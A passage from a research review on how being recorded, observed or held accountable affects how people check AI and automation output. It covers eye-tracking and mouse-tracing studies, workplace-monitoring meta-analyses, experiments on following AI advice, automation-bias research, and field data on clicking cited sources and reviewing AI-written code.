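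Lohse and Johnson compared Mouselab with an eye tracker in *A Comparison of Two Process Tracing Methods for Choice Tasks* (1997). People chose between apartments and between gambles. The two methods gave significantly different results on ten measures, including which options people chose. With Mouselab, people needed more time to take in the information and tended to go through it more systematically.

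Lohse and Johnson attribute the more systematic search to the extra time. A glance takes almost no time, so people looking at an open display can jump around and look at the same figure several times. When every look requires a mouse movement, it makes more sense to go in order and remember what each box contained. People may also infer from the grid which facts matter, since a researcher has already picked them out and given each one a box.

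Franco-Watkins and Johnson, in *Applying the decision moving window to risky choice* (2011), cite work by Glöckner and Betsch as evidence that tracing people's search with a mouse can change the search. They think eye tracking can overcome some of the problems with mouse tracing. But eye tracking relies on the assumption that people attend to whatever they are looking at, which is not always true, for example when someone is reading a long report.

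This matters for AI research because hiding sources behind buttons is a convenient way to count checks. If the sources appear next to ten claims, an analyst who doubts three of them might glance back and forth three times between each doubtful claim and its source, making nine looks and no clicks. If the sources are behind buttons, the same analyst might open all ten in order, once each. The researcher would record ten checks and describe the analyst as thorough and methodical, even though the buttons caused the analyst to check that way.

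The buttons could also make people check less. An analyst in a hurry may decide that opening a source is too much trouble, and accept a false claim they would have caught if the source had already been visible. Similar small efforts may partly explain why people in the two silent experiments compared earlier opened links to other websites much less often than evidence inside the task window.

Hidden sources can distort comparisons too. For example, a tool might highlight doubtful figures. If people can see every source, the highlighting may add little because they may glance at most of the sources anyway. It helps more when each source takes a click, because people can use it to choose which few to open. A study with hidden sources could therefore find a large benefit that mostly disappears in a product that displays them.

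Added clicks may also have affected the earlier finding, from a computer log, that thinking aloud doesn't change how much people look up. If participants had to open each item to read it, they may already have been searching more slowly and carefully than usual, whether or not they were thinking aloud. Thinking aloud would then have had less left to change.

### Knowing about an eye tracker or a camera

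Eye trackers avoid the extra clicks, but people usually know when they are in front of one. *Eye tracker as an implied social presence* (Wong and Stephen, 2019) describes an experiment by Risko and Kingstone in which 24 students worked alone on a computer task in a room with a swimsuit calendar on display. Half wore an eye tracker, while a hidden camera filmed the others. The students with the tracker were less likely to look at the calendar. In a repeat of the experiment, people who wore a tracker they believed was switched off looked at the calendar about as much as people without one. So people avoided looking because they believed somebody was recording their gaze, not because they were wearing the equipment.

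Wong and Stephen then tested the effect in a more ordinary laboratory task. They showed 63 students in Malaysia short videos of people and objects, and later tested the students' recognition of the people. Two webcams disguised as eye trackers stood on top of the monitor. The researchers kept the cameras' lights on for one group. For the other group, they turned the lights off and said they would not track eye movements, but a real tracker in the monitor recorded everyone.

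Students who thought the eye tracker was on looked less at people's chests and waists than those who thought it was off. They also looked longer at women's mouths and less at their eyes. Wong and Stephen interpret this as good manners, since staring at someone's body or eyes can be rude. They had predicted that the tracker would not affect how people looked at objects such as a bouncing ball, because staring at an object is not rude.

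An eye tracker might change how people check even though nobody minds them staring at a paragraph, because most people accept that they ought to read the evidence before they approve a claim. An analyst who knows about the tracker might look at each source for a respectable time without taking much in. The recording would then show more checking, but d′ would stay the same.

The effect may also depend on who people think will see the recording. *Implying social interaction and its influence on gaze behavior to the eyes* describes an experiment in which Gobel and colleagues showed people videos of faces. For half the videos, they told participants that a webcam was recording them and that the people in the videos would later watch the footage. Participants looked less at the eyes of high-status people during these videos than during the others, but this was not true for low-status people.

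Applying these results to screen recording takes some guesswork. A screen recording doesn't show the participant's face, but it does show abandoned searches, long pauses and sources closed after two seconds. A participant who expects a manager to watch the recording has more reason to tidy up this behaviour than one who expects a program to count the clicks and delete the file.

### Does the effect of a tracker fade?

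People may forget about a recorder after a while. *How we browse* (Lut, Wang and colleagues, 2021) looked for signs of this in 31 people, mostly students at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who installed a browser extension that recorded their clicks, typing and movements between pages for 14 days. The researchers expected participants to be most aware of the extension soon after giving consent, so they compared the first week with the second. They found no significant change in how much people browsed or in what kinds of website they visited. Only two of the 31 said afterwards that they had changed their browsing to keep information about themselves private.

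This comparison can detect only a reaction that fades. The table shows how many sources the imaginary analyst might open per report in each of three cases.

| Reaction to the log | Before logging | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lasting | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Fading | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Without the column for the period before logging, a researcher can't tell the first row from the second. Lut and colleagues acknowledge that they could not record people before obtaining consent, and that 14 days may be too short for participants to forget about the extension.

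The study was also small, with 31 participants. They browsed for an average of 146 minutes a day, but the amount varied enormously from person to person. If the change in a person's daily average from one week to the next had a standard deviation of 60 minutes, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 30 minutes, a fifth of their browsing. It could easily have missed a smaller change. Participants could also turn the extension off before visiting a website they wanted to keep private.

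Toth and Trifonova report a similar result for phones in *Somebody's Watching Me*. They found that tracking did not change how many times a day people used their phones or apps, and they judge its effects to be rather weak overall. They still recommend larger samples and better control of outside influences, so the question is still open.

Most studies that log behaviour don't test whether the logging changes it. *Beyond Screen Time* (2026), a study of app use, points out that installing and setting up a logging app makes people aware of it. The paper cites a finding by Hamilton and colleagues that participants in another study largely forgot about such an app, but its own data can't show how much logging affected behaviour.

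Recording's effect on checking is harder to predict than its effect on web browsing in general, where some researchers assume they know the direction. *Exposed* (2025), which measures how much of people's browsing is visible to tracking companies, argues that people who know about the recording may hold back, so the true figures should be at least as high as the recorded ones. That is sensible for general browsing, but an analyst checking AI output might avoid asking a second chatbot because the firm disapproves of it, and open three extra annual reports because these look professional. The log would then show fewer chatbot checks and more report checks than the analyst usually makes.

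Even if logging changes people's behaviour somewhat, it may still be better than relying on their memories. Participants in Lut and colleagues' study estimated that they spent 6.9 hours a day online, but the extension recorded 2.4. Part of the gap is because the extension did not cover phones, but 77% of participants had still overestimated after the researchers adjusted for this. People asked how often they check AI answers could be just as inaccurate.

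### Monitoring at work

Research on electronic monitoring of employees covers far more people, because employers have recorded calls, keystrokes and screens for decades. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020, preprint) combined 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples, probably from many of the same studies. The table gives the correlation between monitoring and each outcome, with 95% confidence intervals. A positive number means monitored people performed better or felt more stress.

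| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, all studies | .05 (−.01 to .12) | −.01 (−.06 to .03) |
| Performance, no reason given for monitoring | −.07 (−.18 to .05) | .03 (−.04 to .10) |
| Performance, monitoring to maintain or appraise performance | .05 (−.01 to .12) | −.04 (−.12 to .05) |
| Stress, all studies | .19 (.15 to .23) | .11 (.05 to .17) |

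On average, monitoring had little or no effect on performance but increased stress, by about 0.4 standard deviations in the first analysis and 0.2 in the second. Siegel and colleagues also looked separately at the quantity and quality of people's work and found no effect on either. This is some evidence that people who know their steps are logged don't rush through more claims and check each one less carefully, although much of the research concerns call centres and simple laboratory tasks.

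Results again vary a good deal around the averages. Ravid and colleagues estimate that the true correlation with performance lies between −.18 and .28 in 80% of settings, so monitoring probably helps in some workplaces and does harm in others. They suspected that the stated purpose matters. Performance was higher when employers monitored people for safety or administrative reasons (.16, interval .01 to .30), a category that includes filming a job to understand how people do it. A researcher recording how people check AI output has a similar purpose. But the two meta-analyses disagree about which of the other purposes is worse, so the evidence that purpose matters is weak.

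Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring correlated with stress in workplaces (.16) but not in laboratory studies (.00). An hour in a laboratory doesn't affect anyone's job, so participants' indifference to a screen recorder there is weak evidence of how employees will react to one that runs for months. The correlation with stress was also higher in studies where the monitoring system gave people feedback on their work (.27) than in those where it didn't (−.02).

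## Does being watched or held to account change how people use AI advice?

People follow an AI's advice less often when somebody will see how often they follow it, and in two experiments their accuracy fell as a result. Making people answer for their decisions has led to more checking in some experiments but not in others. The effect seems to depend on what people think they have to answer for, although few studies have tested this directly.

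### When an evaluator can see how often people follow the AI

In July 2025, Almog hired 450 freelancers in the United States through the job site Upwork, under the company name BuildingAI. Each earned $10 for sorting 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. After each choice they saw an AI's answer, and if it differed from their own, they could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

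The workers also had a reason to care what an evaluator thought of them, because the company said it would invite 30% of them back for the same work at double the pay, guided by scores from a human resources (HR) specialist. In the private condition, the specialist would see only the share of a worker's final answers that were correct. In the public conditions, the specialist would also see how often the worker had changed an answer after seeing the AI's. All workers knew that the specialist had to judge who would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI, so following good advice should have helped them.

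Workers in the private condition switched to the AI's answer on 30.5% of images, compared with 26.2% in the public conditions. Their final accuracy was also higher, at 79.1% compared with 76.4%. Both differences were significant at the 1% level and stayed about the same throughout the 50 images, so workers did not forget about the evaluator during the half hour.

An evaluator would judge everyone in this experiment, including the private group. The comparison therefore shows the effect of letting an evaluator see people's use of AI as well as their accuracy. It doesn't show how people use AI advice when nobody is evaluating them, and being evaluated may already have raised or lowered the 30.5%.

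### Did the workers choose better when to follow the AI?

Rejecting more advice would have made the workers in the public conditions more accurate than the private group if they had rejected only the AI's wrong answers. They spent about 10% longer than the private group on their first answers (23.4 seconds compared with 21.3), but this difference was significant only at the 10% level, and their first answers were no more accurate. When the AI disagreed with them, they took no longer to decide whether to switch.

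Almog also compared their choices with random ones. In the private group, switching raised accuracy from 55.3% to 79.1%, a gain of 23.8 percentage points. Almog then randomly cancelled 14% of that group's switches in the data, to match the number in the public groups, and the gain fell to 20.4 points. The public groups gained 20.3 points, so their extra rejections were no better than random ones. This looks like a change in c, with no improvement in d′.

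However, the task gave workers little opportunity to check the AI's answers. Someone who doubts an AI's label for a blurred image can only look at the image again. The imaginary analyst with a company report can open the annual accounts, and may do so if they want to look independent of the AI. Being watched might then lead to more real checking as well as more rejections.

### A researcher with no power over anyone's pay

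The evaluator in the field experiment, unlike most researchers, could influence who got more work. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) tested whether people react to being watched even without such stakes, using the same image task with 220 people on the research platform Prolific. Everyone had to join a one- or two-minute video call at the end to find out whether they had won a $5 bonus, which depended only on whether one randomly chosen answer was correct. For half of them, the researcher on the call would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average.

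| Measure | Field: private | Field: public | Prolific: bonus result only | Prolific: AI use reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| First answer correct | 55.3% | 56.1% | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% | 80.9% | 78.2% |
| Time on the first answer | 21.3 s | 23.4 s | 14.5 s | 15.9 s |
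| Time deciding whether to switch | 10.1 s | 9.4 s | 6.7 s | 6.1 s |

The effects were almost the same size as in the field experiment, even though the reviewer had no say over the bonus. This suggests researchers can't assume they have little influence just because they don't control anyone's career. But the Upwork workers expected an HR specialist to read an anonymous profile, whereas the Prolific participants knew they would soon discuss their choices with someone face to face. Meeting the evaluator may have made up for the lack of career stakes.

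Participants whose AI use would be reviewed were also more uneasy. Before the call, 42 of 110 said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 of 110 in the other group. In the reviewed group, 38 strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI, compared with 55 in the other group. Some reviewed participants apparently knew they were turning down advice they would otherwise have taken.

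Almog estimates that when these participants kept their own answer instead of switching, they were right only about a quarter of the time. The estimate assumes the AI was right in 85% of those cases, which is its accuracy over all images. The AI was probably right less often when people disagreed with it, and if so, their own answers were even worse than estimated.

In the Prolific experiment, the fall in AI use came almost entirely from participants who weren't white. This comparison was exploratory, and there was no such difference between ethnic groups in the field experiment, which had twice as many people, so the difference may well have been due to chance.

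### What the workers thought the evaluator wanted

The workers' caution makes more sense if they expected the HR specialist to rate them lower for using AI, whatever the official instructions were. To test this, Almog rehired workers from the public conditions and put 93 of them in the specialist's position. They scored 20 profiles of other workers from 0 to 100, seeing only each worker's accuracy and how often that worker had switched to the AI's answer. Their bonus depended partly on the later accuracy of a colleague they were paired with, and they were more likely to be paired with someone they had scored highly.

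An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by one point, and an extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36. These workers therefore deducted slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer. Of the 70 whose scores depended clearly on AI use, 69 gave lower scores to people who used it more. People tend to use both numbers when a profile contains only two, so the penalty might be smaller in a real appraisal with more information.

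The field experiment also suggests that some workers thought using AI would make them seem less confident in their own judgment. At the end of the job, they picked a sentence for the company to include in its public feedback on them. When the feedback would cover only the job, 12% chose a sentence about confidence in their own judgment. When it would also show whether they had used the AI more than average, 26% did. However, Almog had told this second group that heavy AI use might worry future employers, which may have prompted the concern in some of them.

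Half of the workers in the public conditions also read a reassurance that the specialist knew about their strong record on Upwork and had no need to worry about the quality of their work, but they switched to the AI's answer just as rarely as the others. Several said afterwards that they thought the specialist would now expect more of them, and that they had tried to meet this expectation by using less AI. A researcher who tells participants "we already know you're good at this" could raise the same expectation.

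People in studies of AI errors may reject more answers for much the same reason, if they guess that the researcher approves of catching errors. Some of the searchers who thought aloud also worried about how they came across, so this concern isn't limited to people competing for work.

### Accountability for accuracy

Long before chatbots, aviation researchers studied a related problem called automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends without checking it. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't alert them to it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction from the system even though other instruments contradict it, whether or not they checked them.

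In *Automation*, Skitka describes how her group measured these errors with a simple flight simulator. Students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges. An automated aid told them when to press a button. The students knew that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges never were, so they could check any instruction by looking at another part of the screen. Even so, in the first experiment they followed an average of 3.9 of the aid's six wrong instructions. They also missed an average of 2.4 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 0.2.

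If people make these errors because they leave the responsibility to the machine, making them answer for the result should reduce the errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in a flight simulation in 2000. *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants held responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer such errors and checked the automated advice more. In Almog's experiments, by contrast, concern about an evaluator led people to do worse.

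The result did not carry over directly to professionals. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who were used to flying with automation in a simulated airline-type cockpit, and tried to make some of them feel accountable. The attempt had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation were more likely to double-check it against other instruments and made fewer errors.

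That second finding came from an unplanned analysis, and the researchers did not control which pilots felt accountable. Careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Pilots who had checked a lot could also have inferred afterwards that they had felt accountable. Professional pilots may already feel responsible when they enter a study, leaving an experimenter little to add, which would explain why the two results differ. An accountant who signs off reports for a living might react the same way, while a student pretending to be an accountant might not.

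Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to remember seeing warning signals that they would have expected but that had not been there. An interview after the task would therefore give a misleading account of what they had checked.

Accountability can also hide a difference between experimental conditions, which is another case of condition-dependent reactivity. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to tell friends from enemies in a simulated combat task, with an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their decisions. A researcher who made everyone accountable might therefore conclude that the aid's reliability hardly matters, even though it does matter for people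 who aren't held accountable.

### Warning people about errors or reminding them of their responsibility

Kupfer and colleagues applied these ideas to a task that resembles checking AI output at work. They asked 93 people in Graz, mostly psychology students, to imagine they worked in HR and to choose the best five of ten applicants for a job. A dashboard rated how well each applicant suited the position. The researchers had planted three errors in the ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification, and underrated one because it had not recognised an academic title. To notice the errors, participants had to click through from the list of ratings to the applicants' profiles. They did the task twice, for different jobs, with up to ten minutes each time.

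One group read only a description of the dashboard. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that checking all relevant information was essential. A third group read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment and that they were responsible for the decision. This group also expected to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

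| Measure (Kupfer and colleagues) | Description only | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages opened with details on applicants, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Time reading applicants' chats with a chatbot, second job | 15 s | 32 s | 18 s |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

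People who had read the warning checked significantly more than the first group on both measures in the top half of the table, but people who had read about their responsibility did not. Both texts included an instruction to verify the dashboard, so that instruction can't explain the difference. The warning also gave people a reason to think they would find a problem.

The extra checking did not lead to better choices. One reason is that the task was easy, and people who had read only the description already chose more than four of the five right applicants. Another reason is that the warned group spent twice as long on the chats, which could not have revealed the planted errors because the clues were in the profiles. Across all participants, those who opened more pages of details chose better (r = .49 for the first job), but they may already have been more diligent or more able.

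The warned group also rated their own decisions higher than the first group rated theirs, at 4.3 out of 5 against 3.7. Two of the four statements they rated were about whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments unchecked. People who have checked more will score higher on these two, even if their choices are no better.

The experiment is weaker evidence that responsibility makes no difference. With about 30 people in each group, it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.7 standard deviations or larger. Kupfer and colleagues also point out that people in an experiment expect to be evaluated. If all the participants already felt responsible for that reason, a paragraph about data protection law would have added little to that feeling.

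An earlier experiment in the flight simulator had a similar result. Skitka gave 144 students different kinds of training. Some were told they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and others were told they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, the third group followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for students told they could check and 3.3 for those told they had to. The difference between 3.8 and 3.3 was not significant. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no effect either, and nothing reduced the number of events people missed.

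Telling people how a system goes wrong therefore seems to increase checking more than telling them that checking is their duty. This matters for studies of AI use because participant information sheets often mention that AI systems make mistakes, which is close to the warning that made people in Graz open more pages.

### Accountable for what?

Kupfer and colleagues suggest another explanation for their result. Earlier research found that people perform better when they have to answer for how they reach a decision, but not when they have to answer only for how it turns out. The explanation doesn't fit their own experiment very well, because they told the third group that it was responsible for the decision and would have to explain its reasoning, which made the group accountable for the process too. It also doesn't fit the flight simulation of 2000, where making people responsible for accuracy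 was enough to improve performance.

The distinction is still useful, and Almog's experiments add a third possibility, that people may feel accountable for how much they depend on the AI. If the imaginary analyst's manager will count only the errors that reach the client, the analyst should spend time on the claims most likely to be false. If the manager will ask how the analyst checked each claim, the analyst has reason to open at least one source for each of the ten, including the obvious ones. And if the manager will see how much of the AI's draft is left in the final version, the analyst can make a good impression by rewriting sentences that were already correct.

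Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla make a related point about managers in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. People who are held accountable often put in more effort and decide better, but they sometimes try to guess what the person they answer to would prefer, and then they may decide worse. In the flight simulator, the answer the evaluator preferred was also the correct one. Almog's workers believed that the evaluator wanted both accuracy and people who trusted their own judgment, and they gave up some accuracy to show that they trusted their own.

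This account fits most of the results, but it rests on comparing studies that differ in many other ways. The participants ranged from airline pilots to psychology students, and the systems from a warning system to an image classifier. Almog's comparison of private and public conditions is the only direct test among them, because it kept the task and the evaluator the same and changed only the information about AI use. A researcher could extend this design to checking by giving everyone the same AI report and varying whether a reviewer will see their final verdicts, the list of sources they opened or the share of the AI's claims they accepted.

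People can worry about a visible measure of their reliance on AI only if one exists. Almog could count how often workers changed their answers because they gave their own answers first. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft usually leaves no such record, so a manager would have to guess how much of the work came from the AI. A study that records a first answer and then tells participants that researchers will analyse their changes makes their reliance far more visible than it normally is.

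### Another person in the room

A researcher who sits beside a participant may affect their performance even without evaluating anything. Skitka reviews findings that the presence of other people can improve or worsen performance. In a 1920 experiment by Allport, 93% of people thought of more word associations when they worked among others than when they were alone. But other people can also be distracting, and their presence often worsens performance on unfamiliar or complex tasks.

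In 1965, Zajonc proposed that both results occur because the presence of others makes people more motivated to do whatever they would most likely do anyway. They would then do better if that is the right thing to do and worse if it is a mistake. An auditor who habitually traces figures back to their source would do so more reliably with an observer nearby, while someone who habitually skims an AI's answer and accepts it might do that faster. An observer could therefore widen the gap between experts and novices in a study, although nobody seems to have tested this with AI output.

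People who share a task may leave part of it to each other. Harkins and Szymanski found that when people had to spot brief flashes on a computer screen, those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone.

Skitka's experiment comparing kinds of training also tested whether working with a partner affects automation bias. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch the screen and solved multiplication problems in between. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students who worked alone. With 48 pairs and 48 students working alone, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of less than about one error in six.

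A co-pilot also differs from an observer. The second student had work to do and shared the blame for mistakes, so the temptation to rely on the other person could have cancelled out any benefit of being watched. A researcher who is only observing doesn't offer to share the checking, but a participant may still assume the researcher would speak up if something were badly wrong, and could take a moderator's silence after a false claim as confirmation.

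### What hospital studies show about observers

The most direct evidence on observers comes from hospitals. Researchers there often call a change in behaviour under observation the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where workers were studied in the 1920s and 1930s. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, found 19 studies that set out to measure the effects of being observed, answering questions or knowing that one is in a study. Most found some change in behaviour, but their methods and results varied so much that the reviewers could conclude little about how large such effects are or when they occur. They concluded that the field needs new concepts to replace the idea of a single Hawthorne effect.

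A study of hand washing shows how large the effect of an observer can be. Srigley and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, used an electronic system that recorded every use of the soap and hand-rub dispensers in two hospital units for eight months and tracked where the hospital's hygiene auditors were. Staff used dispensers within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times for dispensers out of sight at the same time. The rate was 1.50 in the few minutes before an auditor arrived, so the increase began when the auditor appeared and was limited to dispensers the auditor could see. The rate inside patients' rooms did not change significantly.

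Using a dispenser takes staff only a few seconds, and they know exactly what the auditor is looking for. Opening a source is similar, because the analyst can do it at will and an observer can see it. Recognising a false claim is different, because wanting to make a good impression doesn't make the error easier to spot.

Research on how nurses give out medicines found much less reaction to being observed. In *Validity and reliability of observational methods for studying medication administration errors*, Dean and Barber (2001) had pharmacists accompany nurses on their drug rounds in a British hospital. Nurses made errors at about the same rate on the first observed round as on later ones, and tactful corrections by the pharmacists did not change the rate either. Nobody can count most of these errors without an observer, so the researchers used written records to compare observed and unobserved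 periods. Nurses noted a reason for leaving out a dose equally often in both, but a nurse could be more careful with the medicines in front of a pharmacist and still fill in the chart as usual.

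## Do people check AI output as often in daily use as in studies?

People probably check AI output less often in daily use than in studies, if checking means opening a cited source. In one month of browsing records, people clicked a source cited in a Google AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. In Kim and colleagues' silent online experiment, participants opened sources for 26% of the answers that had them. But the two settings differ in much more than whether a researcher was recording, so the gap doesn't measure reactivity. Studies also don't always make people more careful. In one comparison, radiologists did better in the clinic than in a study of the same images.

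### How often people open sources in ordinary use

The 1% comes from 900 US adults who had agreed to let an app record their browsing in March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, counted a click if the next web address a person visited matched one of the first three sources in the summary.

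Counting only clicks on a summary's sources misses several kinds of checking. Someone who doubted a summary might have clicked an ordinary search result, which happened on another 8% of visits. Even if all those clicks were checks, the total would be only about 9%. But people could also have checked by searching again, going straight to a website they trusted or using another device. The researchers collected the summaries in April, so some may have cited different sources from the summaries people saw in March.

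Whether checking is counted per search or per person matters as much as how it is defined. About 58% of the 900 people saw at least one summary that month, which works out at roughly 24 searches with a summary for each person who saw any. If every such search had an independent 1% chance of a click on a cited source, about 21% of these people would have clicked at least once. The same behaviour could therefore be reported as one visit in a hundred or one person in five.

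Users of one AI research assistant rarely followed links from its reports to papers, though people doing research might be expected to check more. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from users of the assistant, Asta, who had opted in. One of Asta's tools answers scientific questions with a cited report. Users followed a link to a paper from 5.5% of the reports that an AI model rated as high quality and 3.8% of those it rated as low quality.

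Haddad and colleagues treat these clicks as a sign that the user was satisfied, because people who click are more likely to come back. If the clicks came mainly from suspicious readers, worse reports would probably get more of them. So a log can't show whether someone opened a paper to test a claim or because the report made it sound interesting. Readers can also check a claim more easily by clicking its citation in the report, which opens a card with the supporting excerpt. The link counts leave out these checks, even though the excerpt may be all a reader needs.

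*The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) used an AI model to look for signs of fact-checking and other habits in 9,830 anonymised conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. The share of conversations with visible fact-checking was 3.7 percentage points lower when Claude produced something like a document, an app or a piece of code.

That may mean that people trust work that looks finished, or that they check it in ways the chat doesn't record, such as running an app or comparing a document with what they already know. The sample contained only conversations with several exchanges, which excluded those where someone asked one question, accepted the answer and left. It therefore probably overstates how often people question Claude.

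### How often people review code written by AI

Programmers leave better records of their checking. On GitHub, they propose changes to a project through pull requests, which colleagues can review before accepting them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents. About 61% had no recorded review, and AI tools alone had reviewed most of the rest. A person helped review only 16%.

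In projects with both AI-written and human-written code, people took part in reviewing 30% of the AI-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones, so it is unclear whether they neglect AI-written code in particular. But about a quarter of their comments on AI-written code were instructions to a coding assistant, compared with 2% on human-written code.

Other projects review far more of their code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines pull requests accepted into open-source projects run by prominent AI developers and some larger organisations. Somebody other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate for those with AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor,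 so it may reflect who uses AI most rather than how reviewers treat AI-written code.

Reviews can also be cursory. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they did on code in early 2024, before AI agents were common. For code without detected AI use, the figure was 46%. Some of the decline may be harmless, for example if the extra lines are repetitive, but it probably doesn't mean that reviewers are reading more closely.

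Surveys count people instead of changes, so their figures can't be compared directly with these review rates. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 56% of developers said they inspected the lines an agent had changed, and 63% said they compared its output with the requirements. A developer who did either for one change in ten could truthfully say yes. In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

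These records don't capture programmers who read an agent's code carefully before submitting it but never comment. They also don't show unobserved behaviour, because colleagues can see who reviewed a pull request and what they wrote, and the people in the browsing and research-tool logs had agreed to be recorded. However, experiments suggest that background logging has little effect on browsing.

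### How often people check in experiments

Experiments tend to record whether people accepted an answer, but often not whether they checked it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots that companies, hospitals and other organisations offer to the public. All 18 studies in its summary table examined reliance, but only six examined verification. The review found few studies of real customers or patients, who are usually trying to get something done, not judge the chatbot's accuracy.

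Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) did record checking in *The Decision to Verify*. Their 199 participants answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and a browser extension logged any other pages they visited. Some participants always checked and others never did. People's existing views of chatbots mattered more than the features of a particular answer. An average checking rate would therefore describe few of them well and could change a lot if a study happened to recruit more people of one type.

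The final study in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* measured checking by self-report. Its 191 participants judged twelve statements from a chatbot, half of them false, and then chose one of five descriptions of their checking, from "I did not verify any statements" to "I verified all statements". People who scored higher on the critical-thinking questionnaire reported a little more checking, but the score explained only 2% of the variation.

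People in that study were told that the task was about whether they believed AI-generated statements, that they could open the source links to verify a statement, and that they needed no search engine or other AI tool. These instructions clearly encouraged them to click the links and discouraged other ways of checking, whereas a person reading an AI answer at work gets no such instructions.

The table puts the available rates side by side. It includes two earlier experiments in which people worked in silence.

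| Setting | What counted as a check | Rate | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches (Pew Research Center) | Clicking a cited source next | 1% | Visits to pages with an AI summary |
| Asta question answering (Haddad and colleagues) | Opening a page about a cited paper | 3.8% to 5.5% | AI reports |
| AI-written code on GitHub (Duma and colleagues) | A recorded review involving a person | 16% | Pull requests |
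| Accepted AI-assisted code (Bodkin and colleagues) | A formal review by another person | About 72% | Accepted pull requests |
| Online experiment (Kim and colleagues) | Opening at least one source | 26% | Answers with sources |
| Same experiment | Opening a source at least once | 39% | Participants |
| Online experiment (*Show me the evidence*) | Opening both documents for every claim | 64% | Participants |

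Rates of checking in ordinary use run from 1% to about 72%, a wider range than in the experiments. Checking depends on the task and on whether a workplace expects it. The fairest comparison is between the first and fifth rows, because both count clicks on links to cited sources. Even there the tasks differed, since people in the experiment were answering quiz questions, while people on Google were looking up their own.

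### A field experiment with professionals

An experiment at the consulting firm Accenture falls between the two settings. Chakraborty (2024), in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, describes how the firm and MIT gave 140 of Accenture's research professionals 70 hours to write and submit two executive summaries using text from ChatGPT. One group saw highlighting on passages that were correct, possibly wrong or incomplete. Another saw highlighting only for possible errors and omissions, and a third saw none.

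Full highlighting helped people find more errors and omissions but slowed them down. Highlighting only the problems seemed to give the best balance between finding errors and working quickly. Participants did work similar to their usual tasks for their own employer and had almost three days, so they could have checked a figure in the evening or asked a colleague. But they knew what the firm had asked them to do, and the highlighted text pointed them towards the errors.

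Chakraborty, Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, gives no catch rates, so the experiment can't be included in the table. He reports that the three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for, and concludes that they overestimated their ability to spot errors. That doesn't follow, because nobody compared their answers with how well they could find errors without the highlighting. The similar answers do suggest that the highlighting taught people little about AI errors in general.

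### Why the gap does not measure reactivity

Suppose the imaginary analyst checks 10% of an AI system's claims at work and 40% in a study. If the analyst would check 35% in the same study without any recording or observer, only five of the 30 points come from being observed. The other 25 come from the task, but nobody could work out this split from the 10% and 40% figures alone.

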